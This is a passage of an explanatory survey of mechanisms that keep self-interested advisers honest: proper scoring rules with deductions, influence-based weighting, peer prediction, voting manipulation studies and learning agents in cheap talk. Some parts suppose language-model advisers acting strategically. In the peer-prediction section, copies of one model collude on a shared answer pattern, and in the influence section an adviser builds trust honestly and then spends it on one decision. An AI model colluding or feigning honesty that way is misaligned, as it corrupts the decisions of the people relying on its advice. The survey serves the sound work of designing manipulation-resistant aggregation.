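So far the advisers have cared only about their scores. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in a park or a banquet hall, depending on the chance of rain. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and benefits if the mayor books it.

Suppose the mayor books the hall if the forecast is 40% or higher, and the forecaster believes the chance is 30%. Under the quadratic score, reporting 40% lowers the forecaster's expected score by only $(0.4-0.3)^2 = 0.01$, so the forecaster gains by lying if the booking is worth more than that to them. In general, if the booking is worth $v$, the forecaster exaggerates whenever their belief is below the threshold by less than $\sqrt{v}$. With $v = 0.05$, that covers every belief between about 18% and 40%. The quadratic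 score is a weak defence here because it penalises small lies lightly, and a small lie is often enough to change a decision.

Boutilier's solution is to pay the forecaster the quadratic score and deduct $v$ whenever the mayor books the hall. The deduction cancels the forecaster's private benefit, which leaves only the score. Boutilier proves that every payment that makes honesty optimal is a proper score minus whatever the expert gains from the decision. The mayor may need to add a flat fee, since the forecaster could otherwise lose money by taking part.

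The mayor therefore has to know what the booking is worth to the forecaster. If the mayor deducts 0.03 when the true value is 0.05, an incentive of 0.02 remains, and the forecaster exaggerates any belief between about 26% and 40%. Boutilier shows that if the mayor knows each of the expert's possible gains to within a range of width $\delta$, no lie can earn the expert more than $2\delta$. The remaining lies also do limited harm, because they occur near the threshold, where the mayor is almost indifferent between the park and the hall. Keeping the threshold secret reduces the temptation further but doesn't remove it.

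An assistant who can't tell whether adviser 1 wrote draft A has no basis for choosing the deduction. Boutilier's rule also relies on seeing whether it rained wherever the ceremony took place, but the assistant can't see how the client would have replied to an unsent draft.

### Paying with influence

Many aggregators don't pay advisers but give more weight to those who have been accurate. A standard method multiplies each adviser's weight after every round by $1-\eta\ell$, where $\ell$ is the adviser's loss (a measure of its error) and $\eta$ sets how quickly weights change. If advisers want influence, these weights create incentives just as payments would, though the method's designer may not have thought of them that way.

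*Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) shows that an adviser can gain by misreporting when the loss is the absolute error, $|p-r|$. Suppose one adviser believes that an event has a 49% chance, and another is certain that it will happen. The average of their beliefs is about 75%, but the first adviser maximises its expected weight by reporting 0, so the aggregator receives one certain "no" and one certain "yes" and has to break a tie. The example has some practical relevance because the polling site FiveThirtyEight rated pollsters mainly by absolute error at that time.

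An adviser that wants to maximize its weight will report honestly if and only if the factor that multiplies its weight is a proper score. The standard method therefore elicits honest reports when it uses quadratic loss. Roughgarden and Schrijvers found that a group also cannot raise its total expected weight by colluding under rules that use a proper score, because each member's weight depends only on its own report and the outcome.

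Keeping advisers honest adds more error if the aggregator cares about absolute error. In the long run, with honest advisers, a standard method that always picks the side with more weight makes at most about twice the total error of the best adviser. If advisers respond strategically, the same method can make four times the error that the best adviser's true beliefs would have produced. A different proper score, the spherical score, reduces the worst case to about 3.4 times, but no method of this type that keeps advisers honest can reach two.

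However, an adviser's raw weight isn't quite the same as its influence. Doubling every adviser's weight leaves each with the same share of the total, and *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) argues that advisers care about that share. If they do, they can gain by misreporting even under quadratic loss. Suppose there are three advisers with equal weights, $\eta$ is 1/2, adviser 1 believes the event has a 50% chance, and the other two report 0. Adviser 1 maximises its expected share by reporting about 53%. If the event happens, the other two lose half their weight, so each unit of adviser 1's weight is a larger share of the total. Adviser 1 therefore gains by reporting slightly above 50%, which leaves it with more weight if the event happens and less if it doesn't. The distortion is small here, but advisers have to study one another's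 reports to find their best answer, and the aggregator can no longer assume that any report matches the adviser's belief.

Freeman and colleagues' remedy, the Weighted-Score Update, compares each adviser with the group. If $\pi_i$ is adviser $i$'s share, $\ell_i$ its loss and $\bar\ell$ the average loss weighted by share, the new share is

$$\pi_i' = \pi_i\,(1-\eta(\ell_i-\bar\ell)).$$

The new shares already add up to 1, so the aggregator doesn't have to divide them by a total that varies with the outcome. Adviser $i$'s new share falls linearly as its own loss rises, so minimising expected loss also maximises expected influence, and with a proper loss the adviser does both by reporting honestly. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) describes this linearity as a simple, general way to keep advisers honest, and notes that typical learning algorithms lack it.

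The aggregator gives up little accuracy in return. If it sets $\eta$ appropriately, its total expected loss over $T$ rounds with $K$ advisers exceeds the best adviser's by at most $2\sqrt{T\ln K}$. With three advisers and 1,000 rounds, this bound is less than 0.07 a round on a scale from 0 to 1. On data from a FiveThirtyEight forecasting contest, Freeman and colleagues' method did almost as well as the standard one.

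The guarantee covers advisers who care only about their influence in the next round. Freeman and colleagues also describe a method that keeps advisers honest when they care about later rounds too. In simulations, its losses approached the best adviser's. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) addresses the same problem. But these models all assume that advisers want influence for its own sake. An adviser that wants a particular result could report honestly for a hundred rounds, build up a large share of the influence and use it on the one decision it cares about.

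Past accuracy also gives an adviser the same weight on questions it understands and questions it doesn't. In *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) let each language model place a wager $w$ on its prediction, which becomes the prediction's weight. The model's net payment is

$$w\,(s - b - cw),$$

where $s$ is its score, $b$ is a benchmark calculated only from the other models' reports, and $c$ is a constant. A model that expects to beat the benchmark by $a$ does best to wager $a/2c$, so the weights reflect where each model expects to do better than the others. For any positive wager, its best prediction is the honest one. On question-answering and forecasting benchmarks, the method matched the accuracy of systems that learn the weights centrally. An adviser with a stake in the result, though, could use a larger wager to buy influence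 over it.

### When nobody ever sees the outcome

If no outcome will ever be available, the assistant can only compare an adviser's report with the other reports. Paying advisers on this basis is called peer prediction. The crudest version pays advisers for agreeing, which encourages anyone with an unusual opinion to hide it. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a better scheme in 2005. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) credits them with the first scheme that, without verifying reports, has an equilibrium in which all advisers are honest and each would expect to earn strictly less by lying.

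They proposed turning each report into a forecast of another adviser's report and scoring it with a proper scoring rule. Suppose two advisers each say whether a draft is good enough to send. The assistant knows that their honest opinions match 80% of the time and that "yes" and "no" are equally common. If adviser 1 says "yes", the assistant treats that as a forecast of an 80% chance that adviser 2 will say "yes". If adviser 1 says "no", the forecast chance of a "yes" is 20%. If adviser 2 is honest, adviser 1 expects a quadratic score of 0.84 for telling the truth and 0.48 for lying.

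The two advisers can earn more by always saying "yes" without reading the draft. The 80% forecast then always comes true, and each earns 0.96. Neither can gain by changing its answer alone, so this too is an equilibrium. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof that with two advisers, one yes/no question and no other information from the advisers, any scheme in which honesty is an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more.

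The assistant also has to know in advance how the advisers' opinions are related. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, removes this requirement. Each adviser gives its own answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. It is paid for accurate predictions and for choosing an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted. For example, 89% of a large group might answer "yes" when asked whether a draft is good. If they expect 80% of the others to say "yes" and the rest expect 20%, the average prediction is about 73%, so "yes" is more common than predicted and earns a bonus. People who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than others do, so an adviser's honest answer is also its best guess at which answer will earn the bonus.

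Under the truth serum, advisers earn the most in the equilibrium where they all report honestly, but *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) notes that this guarantee requires a very large number of respondents. A later version works for small groups, but advisers can earn the maximum by all giving the same answer, so neither version suits a manager with three advisers.

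### Scoring agreement across many questions

Dasgupta and Ghosh found a way to avoid rewarding uninformative agreement, using the fact that advisers often answer many similar questions. Their score rewards two advisers for agreeing about the same draft, then subtracts how often their answers agree on different drafts, because their overall habits would produce that much agreement anyway.

1. Pick a draft that both advisers judged. Give adviser 1 a point if their answers match.
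2. Pick a second draft that only adviser 1 judged and a third that only adviser 2 judged. Take away a point if those answers match.

With the same figures as before, honest advisers agree about the same draft 80% of the time. Their answers on unrelated drafts match 50% of the time, because both answers are equally common. The expected score is therefore $0.8-0.5 = 0.3$.

| Adviser 1 | Adviser 2 | Match on same draft | Match on different drafts | Adviser 1's score |
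|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 80% | 50% | 0.3 |
| Always "yes" | Honest | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always "yes" | Always "yes" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Reverses every answer | Honest | 20% | 50% | −0.3 |
| Reverses every answer | Reverses every answer | 80% | 50% | 0.3 |

Always saying "yes" is still an equilibrium, but it earns fewer points than honesty, and so does answering at random. Advisers therefore also have a reason to read the drafts. If the effort of reading a draft is worth less than 0.3 points to an adviser, reading it and reporting honestly is better for the adviser than guessing. If the effort is worth more, the assistant can raise the value of a point.

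The last row shows that a weakness remains, because two advisers who both swap "yes" and "no" earn as much as two honest ones. No score based only on how the answers match could distinguish the two cases. But the advisers would have to agree to swap, and they would gain nothing by it. Dasgupta and Ghosh also prove that if there is even a small chance that each question has a trusted adviser who answers honestly and is right more often than not, full effort and honesty become essentially the only equilibrium. The assistant doesn't need to know who the trusted advisers are.

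Exact agreement can be too strict a test when questions have more than two answers. If advisers grade drafts from 1 to 5, for example, a 4 from one makes both a 4 and a 5 from another more likely. Shnayder and colleagues therefore give credit for any pair of answers that honest advisers would give together more often than by chance. The assistant has to know these pairs or estimate them from many questions. With this method, advisers always earn more by reporting honestly than by answering without looking, and no other strategy earns them more, though some informed ones may earn as much.

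A ranking can also supply yes/no answers, since it puts every pair of drafts in order. But the score assumes that the questions are independent and alike. The six comparisons among four drafts aren't independent, because an adviser who puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C. An assistant would do better to take one pair from each of many ranking jobs.

### Adding a stake in the ranking

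Peer prediction normally assumes that advisers care only about the payment. Shnayder and colleagues say that this assumption excludes a reviewer who misreports a restaurant's quality to bring it more business. It also excludes Adviser 1, who wants A to win.

Let $s$ be what a false answer gains the adviser through the ranking, and let $k$ be the payment for each point. Against an honest colleague, the adviser expects $0.3k$ from honesty and $-0.3k+s$ from reversing its answer. Honesty pays better only if

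$$0.6k > s.$$

The same condition applies to a single lie. A false answer lowers the chance of a match on that draft from 80% to 20% but leaves the chance of a match on unrelated drafts at 50%.

If a lie is worth $30 to an adviser, a point has to be worth more than $50. An honest adviser then earns about $15 a question. The assistant doesn't know which questions advisers have a stake in, so it has to pay this much on all of them, which comes to $4,500 for three advisers and 100 questions. Advisers would also sometimes owe $50 on a question. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding one point to every score to prevent this, but that would raise the average payment to $65. But the value of a lie, $s$, depends on the chance that it changes the ranking. If that happens only one time in ten, a lie is worth $30 when the result is worth $300 to the adviser.

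The required payment rises sharply when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose advisers say "yes" to 90% of drafts and agree about 90% of them. Their answers on unrelated drafts match 82% of the time, so an honest adviser earns only 0.08 points. An adviser who falsely says "no" to a good draft loses 0.89 points for disagreeing about it, but recovers 0.80 because a rare answer seldom matches on unrelated drafts. The net loss is less than 0.09 points, so $k$ has to be more than eleven times $s$. An adviser therefore loses especially little by falsely rejecting a good rival when most drafts are good. Asking which of two drafts is better, and showing them in random order, avoids this problem by keeping the two answers equally common.

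Raising $k$ doesn't help if advisers can influence the answer used to score them. An adviser's colleague might read its report before answering, or a language model might read the report and then decide how well the adviser did. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, shows that honesty survives if

$$\gamma > D + 2L\varepsilon.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the amount by which honesty would pay better if there were no outside stake or influence, $D$ is the stake in the decision, $L$ measures how much the payment depends on the scoring answer, and $\varepsilon$ is the most that the adviser's report can shift the probabilities of that answer. In the example with two equally common answers, $\gamma$ is $0.6k$. If the adviser can influence only the colleague's answer about the draft in question, $L$ is $k$, and the condition becomes

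$$k(0.6-2\varepsilon) > s.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, deterring a lie worth $30 requires paying more than $75 a point instead of $50. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$ or more, the condition fails for every $k$, since larger payments also make it more profitable to influence the scoring answer. The assistant should therefore collect the colleague's answer before showing anyone adviser 1's report. The report can still affect which draft the manager sends.

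### Shared errors and collusion

Peer prediction rewards advisers for using any signal they share, which may not be the one the principal cares about. Suppose half of all drafts are longer than 200 words, and length has nothing to do with quality. If both advisers say "yes" to every long draft and "no" to every short one, they always agree about the same draft, and their answers on unrelated drafts match half the time. They earn $1-0.5 = 0.5$, more than the 0.3 for honest reading, with much less work. Models that share a mistaken preference for long drafts would earn the same 0.5 while reporting honestly.

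For the same reason, the scheme penalises an adviser for reporting what only it knows, which is the information the manager most needs. If adviser 1 knows that none of the others has heard about the rejected price in B, its best forecast is that they will approve of B, and an honest "no" will probably lose it points.

Shnayder and colleagues discuss a proposal to check a random sample of answers against the truth. In the example, an honest adviser is right about 89% of the time if the advisers' errors are independent, while one who judges by length is right half the time. If a checked answer earns one point when correct, minus the half-point that guessing would earn, the assistant has to check about a third of all answers for honest reading to pay more than judging by length. If the assistant multiplies the payment for checked answers by ten, checking 5% is enough. The checks require someone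 who can establish the truth, and for "a good one" that may have to be the manager.

Advisers can also choose a shared pattern deliberately. Suppose several advisers work for a company that wrote half the drafts, and they agree to say "yes" to its drafts and "no" to all others. If quality is unrelated to who wrote a draft, they earn 0.5 on average when the assistant compares two of them and 0 when it compares one of them with an honest adviser. If more than 60% of the colleagues the assistant might compare each of them with are also colluding, they earn more on average than the 0.3 they would get if everyone were honest. They also get the ranking they want, and raising $k$ only increases the reward for collusion.

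Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that advisers can't collude because they don't know whose answers the assistant will compare with theirs. Hiding names may be enough to stop strangers on a crowdsourcing site from colluding, but it does much less against copies of one model, which can follow the same pattern without communicating.

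## Simulations of manipulation and of learning advisers

The payment needed to keep an adviser honest depends on how often a lie would change the result and whether the adviser could find that lie. Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem shows only that profitable lies exist. Computer scientists have since studied how hard these lies are to find, how often they work, and how much an adviser gains from them when it knows only part of what the others will report.

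### Finding a lie

*The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1989) describes a simple procedure for manipulating many rules. An adviser who knows the other reports and wants a certain option to win puts that option first, then fills the lower places in order, each time with any option that can go there without stopping the favourite from winning. If no option fits, the favourite can't win whatever the adviser reports.

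Adviser 1 could have used this procedure under Borda. The other two reports give A 4 points, B 6, and C and D 1 each. Putting A first brings it to 7 points. B would have 8 in second place, so C goes there instead. B would tie with A in third place, so D goes there and B goes last. The resulting report, ACDB, is the same lie adviser 1 told.

With $m$ options, the procedure needs at most about $m^2$ checks. It works for plurality, Borda, minimax (which selects the option whose worst pairwise result is least bad) and Copeland's rule (which counts pairwise wins minus losses). Under these rules, an option's score depends only on which options the adviser ranks below it, so filling the lower places doesn't change the scores of options already placed.

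Bartholdi and colleagues then found a rule for which the procedure fails. Second-order Copeland, which chess federations use in some form, breaks ties by adding up the scores of the opponents each tied option has beaten. Moving C above D can raise C's score, which also helps every rival that has beaten C. The adviser may therefore have to consider whole rankings instead of one place at a time.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into an election. The puzzle asks for true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Each condition becomes a rival that is tied with the favourite but three tie-break points behind it. The rival can catch up only if three particular options all win their remaining contests, which corresponds to the condition failing. The favourite therefore wins outright only if the adviser can satisfy every condition at once. This puzzle is NP-complete,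 which means nobody knows an algorithm that solves every large case in a reasonable time, so manipulating the rule is just as hard.

Bartholdi and James Orlin soon proved that instant runoff is also hard for a single adviser to manipulate. That raised the hope that an aggregator could accept a manipulable rule as long as calculating how to manipulate it was too difficult.

### Why hardness protects so little

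These results describe what happens as the number of options grows. With only a few options, an adviser who knows the other reports can try every possible ranking, since four drafts have 24 and six have 720.

Hardness results also concern the worst case, and typical cases may be easy. *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (Walsh, 2010) tested this on millions of instant-runoff elections. When 128 voters ranked 128 candidates at random, Walsh's program took an average of about three minutes on a desktop computer to find a successful lie or prove that there was none. The best earlier algorithm had a worst-case running time proportional to $1.62^m$ for $m$ candidates, which exceeds $10^{26}$ when $m = 128$. In Walsh's experiments, each additional candidate increased the search by only about 0.8%.

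This also works when the votes aren't random. Walsh got similar results with correlated votes, with the rankings that ten teams of scientists gave to 32 possible trajectories for NASA's Mariner spacecraft, and with votes from a university hiring committee. In earlier work on the veto rule, which elects the candidate with the fewest last-place votes, Walsh found a hard case, where the votes were highly correlated and the election was almost tied. Adding one voter with an unrelated ranking made it easy again.

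An aggregator therefore shouldn't rely on a useful lie being hard to calculate. But even when advisers can easily calculate whether a lie would work, they may usually find that none does. In Walsh's random elections, a single voter's chance of changing the result fell as the number of voters grew.

### How often a lie works

Suppose a panel votes by plurality, one adviser's favourite has no chance, and the others choose at random between two leading options. If the adviser's vote matters only when the others split evenly, it matters about 18% of the time with 20 other advisers and 2.5% with 1,000. Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) note in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* that the share of cases in which any single voter can manipulate plurality falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ voters. Manipulation by one adviser is therefore mostly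 a problem for small panels.

They also asked whether a cleverly designed rule could make successful lies vanishingly rare. Suppose every adviser's true ranking is random, and one adviser, also chosen at random, replaces its ranking with another random one. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of results that a designer would have to change to turn the rule into a dictatorship or a choice between two options. With three options, and a rule that treats them alike, the lie succeeds with probability at least

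$$\frac{C\varepsilon^2}{n},$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the rule or on the number of advisers. A rule can make successful lies very rare only by coming close to one of the unattractive rules that Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem allows.

With three options, this result has no bearing on computational difficulty, since there are only six rankings to try. *The Geometry of Manipulation* (Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel, 2009) extended the result to four or more options for rules that treat the options alike, and *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (Mossel and Rácz, 2011) extended it to rules that do not. The result therefore also covers aggregators such as a search engine in child-safe mode, which must never put certain pages first.

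Mossel and Rácz's lie is very crude. It takes four neighbouring options in an adviser's ranking and shuffles them. They prove that the share of sets of rankings in which some adviser could gain from such a shuffle is at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon^{15}}{10^{39}\,n^{67}\,k^{166}}$$

for $n$ advisers and $k$ options. For three advisers and four options, that is less than one in $10^{170}$, so the formula is useless as an estimate. Mossel and Rácz say that they made no attempt to find the best constants. What matters is that the bound falls as a power of $n$ and $k$, and not exponentially. Random shuffling therefore can't become hopeless as quickly as the number of possible rankings grows, and hardness can't hide every opportunity.

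This argument assumes that all rankings are equally likely, which isn't true of real advisers' rankings. Friedgut and colleagues also point out that a few advisers might have all the opportunities to manipulate, while most could never do so efficiently. The theorems rule out perfect protection from manipulation, but they don't show that an adviser on a particular panel will often gain by lying.

### Lying with partial information

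A real adviser rarely knows every other report. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, measured what one can achieve with less. They trained over 100,000 neural networks of 26 sizes, each to act as one voter among 5 to 21, with 3 to 6 candidates. A network received its own voter's utilities (how much each candidate was worth to that voter) and one of six kinds of information about the honest ballots:

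- how many first places each candidate had;
- the order of the candidates by first places;
- the majority margin between each pair of candidates;
- only which candidate in each pair had the majority;
- which candidate had the majority, and how the margins compared in size;
- who would win if everyone were honest.

The network gave a probability to every possible ranking, including the honest one, and submitted the most probable. During training, Holliday and colleagues used the full ballots to work out which rankings would have been best, and adjusted the network to make those rankings more probable.

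They measured a report's profitability by how much it improved on honesty:

$$\frac{\text{expected utility of the report} - \text{expected utility of honesty}}{\text{utility of the best candidate} - \text{utility of the worst}}.$$

If adviser 1 valued A at 1, B at 0.8 and D at 0, the profitability of getting A instead of B would be 0.2. Profitability is negative when a lie leads to a worse result for the adviser. Holliday and colleagues averaged profitability over thousands of random elections for each network, and compared it with the average for an ideal manipulator who saw every ballot and always submitted the best ranking.

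They tested eight rules. Three were plurality, Borda and instant runoff. The other five always elect a majority favourite (a candidate who beats every rival one to one) if there is one, and differ in what they do otherwise:

| Rule | When there is no majority favourite |
|---|---|
| Minimax | Elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest |
| Split Cycle | Ignores the narrowest defeat in each majority cycle and elects whoever is then undefeated |
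| Stable Voting | Uses a further procedure to choose among the Split Cycle winners |
| Nanson | Repeatedly removes candidates with below-average Borda scores |
| Black | Elects the Borda winner |

Borda was easy to exploit. Even small networks learned to do it knowing only which candidate in each pair had the majority. That information is probably enough to identify the strongest rival, and ranking a rival last under Borda always lowers its score. Black's rule inherited some of this weakness.

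In two of the three models that Holliday and colleagues used to generate elections, large enough networks learned to gain from misreporting under all eight rules using only the pairwise majorities, though the gains varied enormously. Knowing the size of the margins increased the gains much only under Borda and Black's rule. Counts of first places were far less useful. With six candidates, they let the networks exploit plurality and perhaps Borda, but none of the other rules. An aggregator that publishes who beat whom may therefore help manipulators more than one that publishes counts of first places, unless it uses plurality.

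The ideal manipulator gained more under instant runoff than under some of the other rules, but with most kinds of information the networks achieved little of that gain. To manipulate instant runoff, a voter usually has to change the order in which candidates drop out, and it is hard to infer that order from pairwise majorities. Surprisingly, networks that knew only who would win an honest vote, one of the sparsest kinds of information, achieved 30–40% of the ideal manipulator's gain. Under Minimax and Split Cycle, networks with the same information had a loss or almost no gain.

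Minimax and Split Cycle resisted manipulation best overall. In the third model, where voters and candidates are points on a plane and voters prefer candidates close to them, even the best networks couldn't profit from lying under Minimax, Split Cycle or Nanson. Such elections usually have a majority favourite, so a liar has to create a cycle to change the result, and chances to do so are rare and hard to recognise. In the other two models, networks with pairwise information profited about as little from lying under Minimax and Split Cycle as under instant runoff.

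Two smaller findings are relevant to choosing a panel. Stable Voting was barely manipulable with 11 voters but more manipulable with 10, because an even number of voters can produce exact pairwise ties, which give a single voter more power. Adding candidates increased what an ideal manipulator could gain, but the networks captured a smaller share of that gain as the number of candidates rose from three to six.

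The study gives another reason to doubt that computational hardness protects against manipulation. Nanson's rule is NP-hard to manipulate when the number of candidates can grow, yet the networks learned to manipulate it profitably in two of the models.

These figures probably understate what a capable adviser could do. The networks were simple and had only one guess at each election, and their failure to learn a profitable strategy doesn't show that none exists. On the other hand, they trained on the same kind of election they later faced, and every other voter was honest. The method stops at six candidates because it needs a separate output for each ranking, and seven candidates would require 5,040. The experiments didn't cover the Kemeny rule or measure whether the lies harmed the other voters. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026), covered in a later section, studies similar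 questions with language models.

### When several advisers lie together

Holliday and colleagues studied only one manipulator at a time. Coalitions have many more opportunities to manipulate, and they don't become harmless as the panel grows. In Walsh's instant-runoff experiments with $n$ honest voters and $n$ candidates, a group of about $\sqrt{n}$ voters who all cast the same ballot could make a randomly chosen candidate win about half the time. With 64 honest advisers, eight copies of one model would be enough to do this.

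In *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, Durand (2026) compares rules using a simple model in which each adviser holds a common ranking with probability $\theta$ and a random one otherwise. A rule counts as manipulable if a coalition that knew all the reports could gain by misreporting.

Plurality shows how this works. Suppose there are four options and A heads the common ranking. In a large group, A gets a share $\theta + (1-\theta)/4$ of the first places. The advisers who prefer B to A make up a share $(1-\theta)/2$, and if they all vote for B, then B wins whenever

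$$\frac{1-\theta}{2} > \theta + \frac{1-\theta}{4},$$

which means whenever $\theta$ is below 20%. As the group grows, the chance that a coalition can manipulate the result approaches 100% below this threshold and 0% above it. Durand proves that every common rule that works from rankings has such a threshold. A lower one is better, because it means that less agreement is enough to make the rule safe.

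| Rule | Threshold with 4 options | Threshold with 10 options |
|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 0% | 0% |
| Minimax, Split Cycle | 14% | 14% |
| Kemeny, Nanson | 18% | 23% |
| Black | 25% | 25% |
| Plurality | 20% | 29% |
| Borda | 40% | 73% |

The thresholds for Kemeny apply only to the option it ranks first. Borda does badly because each coalition member can raise B and push A to the bottom at the same time.

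Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, explains the zero. Suppose A has more than an equal share of first places in every set of options that includes it (more than half in any pair, more than a third in any three, and so on). To elect B, a coalition must get A eliminated while B is still in the running. But any adviser who ranks A first among the remaining options prefers A to B, and so has no reason to join. A therefore keeps all its first places, and because these are more than an equal share, it can't come last and be eliminated. In Durand's model, even a slight tendency towards a common ranking gives A this share in every set once the group is large enough.

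The predictions were fairly accurate on real data. Durand tested the rules on rankings derived from Netflix film ratings and on ballots from political elections. For five candidates, the order of the thresholds closely matched the order of the rules by how often coalitions could manipulate them. The main exceptions were two rules not in the table. On the Netflix data, coalitions could manipulate instant runoff in fewer than 12% of cases for any number of candidates from 3 to 11.

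However, all of these elections had at least 1,000 voters. On a panel of five, chance can easily outweigh a weak common tendency, and there may be no option with the protection that A had. This may partly explain why Holliday and colleagues' ideal manipulator did well under instant runoff even when acting alone. For a small panel, Minimax has the more consistent record across the two kinds of study.

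### When adviser and principal both learn

So far the rule has stayed fixed while the advisers looked for ways to exploit it. In cheap talk, the principal can also change how they respond to a message. Crawford and Sobel's equilibria describe what fully rational players could settle on, but not whether players learning by trial and error would reach the same outcome.

In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) simulated this with two learning programs, which can stand for the salesperson and the manager from the earlier example. The salesperson sees the best discount, which is one of six values from 0 to 1, and sends the manager one of six messages. The manager then chooses one of 11 discounts. The messages have no meaning at the start.

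Both programs use Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. The salesperson's program keeps a table with an estimated payoff for each message in each state. After every round, it moves the estimate for the message it sent slightly towards the payoff it received. It usually sends the message with the highest estimate but sometimes tries others. The manager's program does the same for discounts. Both programs experiment less over the run until they stop changing, after about 200,000 to 3 million rounds.

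Over 1,000 runs at each level of bias, the programs nearly always settled on an equilibrium in which each message covered an unbroken range of states. They conveyed less information as the bias rose:

- With almost no bias, every state got its own message.
- With biases up to 0.1, complete honesty was still an equilibrium, because the states were 0.2 apart and exaggerating by a whole step would overshoot. The programs nevertheless slid into vaguer language well before that point.
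- With biases between 0.1 and 0.3, they reached either the most informative equilibrium or the next best.
- With larger biases, the only equilibrium was babbling.

Longer experimentation brought the results closer to the most informative equilibrium. The main pattern held across different numbers of states, messages and discounts, and across different ways of valuing errors. In one variation, where low states were more likely than high ones, the manager surprisingly did worse than by ignoring the salesperson, while the salesperson did better. Condorelli and Furlan say they have no convincing explanation but suspect the manager sometimes had several equally good responses.

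### When the principal keeps up

The results differ when the principal adapts much faster than the adviser. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) study a Q-learning sender whose receiver always knows how the sender is currently using its messages and responds optimally. Their motivating example is a rental platform that suggests prices to hosts, who decide whether to follow the advice.

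If the two sides want the same thing, the sender learns to be informative even if its messages mean nothing at first. In simulations with 21 states, communication always delivered at least 98% of the value of full information, but experimentation kept it from ever reaching 100%. Since any message might be a random trial, the receiver cautiously chooses an action closer to the middle of the scale. The sender then learns to exaggerate to make up for that caution, and states near the ends of the scale come to share messages.

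Calvano and colleagues prove that, with 21 states and a bias above 0.025, the learning sender doesn't converge to any equilibrium of Crawford and Sobel's model. Since it could converge only to one of those equilibria, its use of messages must keep changing.

An example with a bias of 0.1 shows how. Suppose message $c$ currently means that the right discount is 0.30.

1. When the right discount is 0.20, the salesperson wants 0.30, and so learns to send $c$ in that case too.
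2. The manager notices that $c$ now covers both 0.20 and 0.30, and responds with about 0.25.
3. When the right discount is 0.30, the salesperson wants 0.40, and moves on to a message that produces a higher discount.
4. Only the state 0.20 still uses $c$, so the manager now reads $c$ as 0.20.

The same thing happens throughout the lower part of the scale, and the messages gradually inflate. Eventually the salesperson stops sending the message that once meant the lowest discount, except in random trials. Those trials are equally likely in every state, so the manager responds to the message with the average, 0.50. The salesperson wants that response when the right discount is 0.40, so he starts using the message again near the middle of the scale, and the cycle continues. Calvano and colleagues compare the pattern to an escalator. Near the top of the scale there are no higher messages to move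 to, so those states permanently share one or a few messages.

In their simulations, both sides did better on average than in the best of Sobel and Crawford's equilibria. In an equilibrium, the salesperson must have no temptation to exaggerate, which is possible only if the messages are vague. The learning salesperson is always tempted but takes time to act on each temptation, and the manager reinterprets the messages as they change. So at most moments, most of the lower states still have messages that distinguish them, and this extra precision benefits both sides.

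Reducing experimentation very slowly nearly always led to full honesty when interests were aligned, but it lowered the adviser's final payoff when the adviser was biased. A designer who doesn't know whether the adviser is biased therefore can't choose a schedule that suits both cases.

The most important difference between the two studies is probably how quickly the receiver adapts. Condorelli and Furlan's manager learns from its own payoffs at about the same pace as the salesperson, and both gradually stop experimenting, so their behavior can settle into an equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues' receiver responds to every change immediately, and their sender never entirely stops experimenting. Their results also hold for a receiver that has to learn, as long as it learns faster than the sender. But the studies also differ in the number of states, and neither varied one feature at a time to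 test which produces the cycles. Both have only one adviser, so they don't show what happens when several learning advisers compete for influence.

A principal can't count on the better outcome, because it depends on knowing what the messages mean now. Calvano and colleagues expect a receiver who lags behind to get less information, though they haven't tested this. In the example, a manager who still reads $c$ as 0.30 after it has come to mean 0.20 would give exactly the discount the salesperson wanted, which is 0.10 too high.

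## Experiments with people

A real ballot doesn't show whether the voter was honest, because nobody else knows what the voter thinks. In a laboratory, experimenters can pay each participant a set amount for each possible result, so they know everyone's true preferences and can count the lies. By changing one condition at a time, they can also find out what causes the lies. But the participants are mostly students who play for an hour or two with a few euros at stake.

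### Lying under the Borda rule

Kube and Puppe (2008), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, put 144 people in Bonn into committees of three. Each member ranked four options, which received 4, 3, 2 and 1 points from first place to last. One member of each committee knew the others' preferences and was in almost the same position as adviser 1. This member's true ranking was ABCD, and the others' were BACD and CBAD. If everyone ranked honestly, B beat A by one point.

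| Informed member's report | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD (honest) | 9 | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| ADCB (makes A win) | 9 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| BACD (makes B safer) | 8 | 11 | 8 | 3 |

The informed member could earn an extra €1.50 by making A win. But A would lead by only one point, so if another member's ballot differed slightly from what was expected, C could win instead, which would cost the informed member €1.80.

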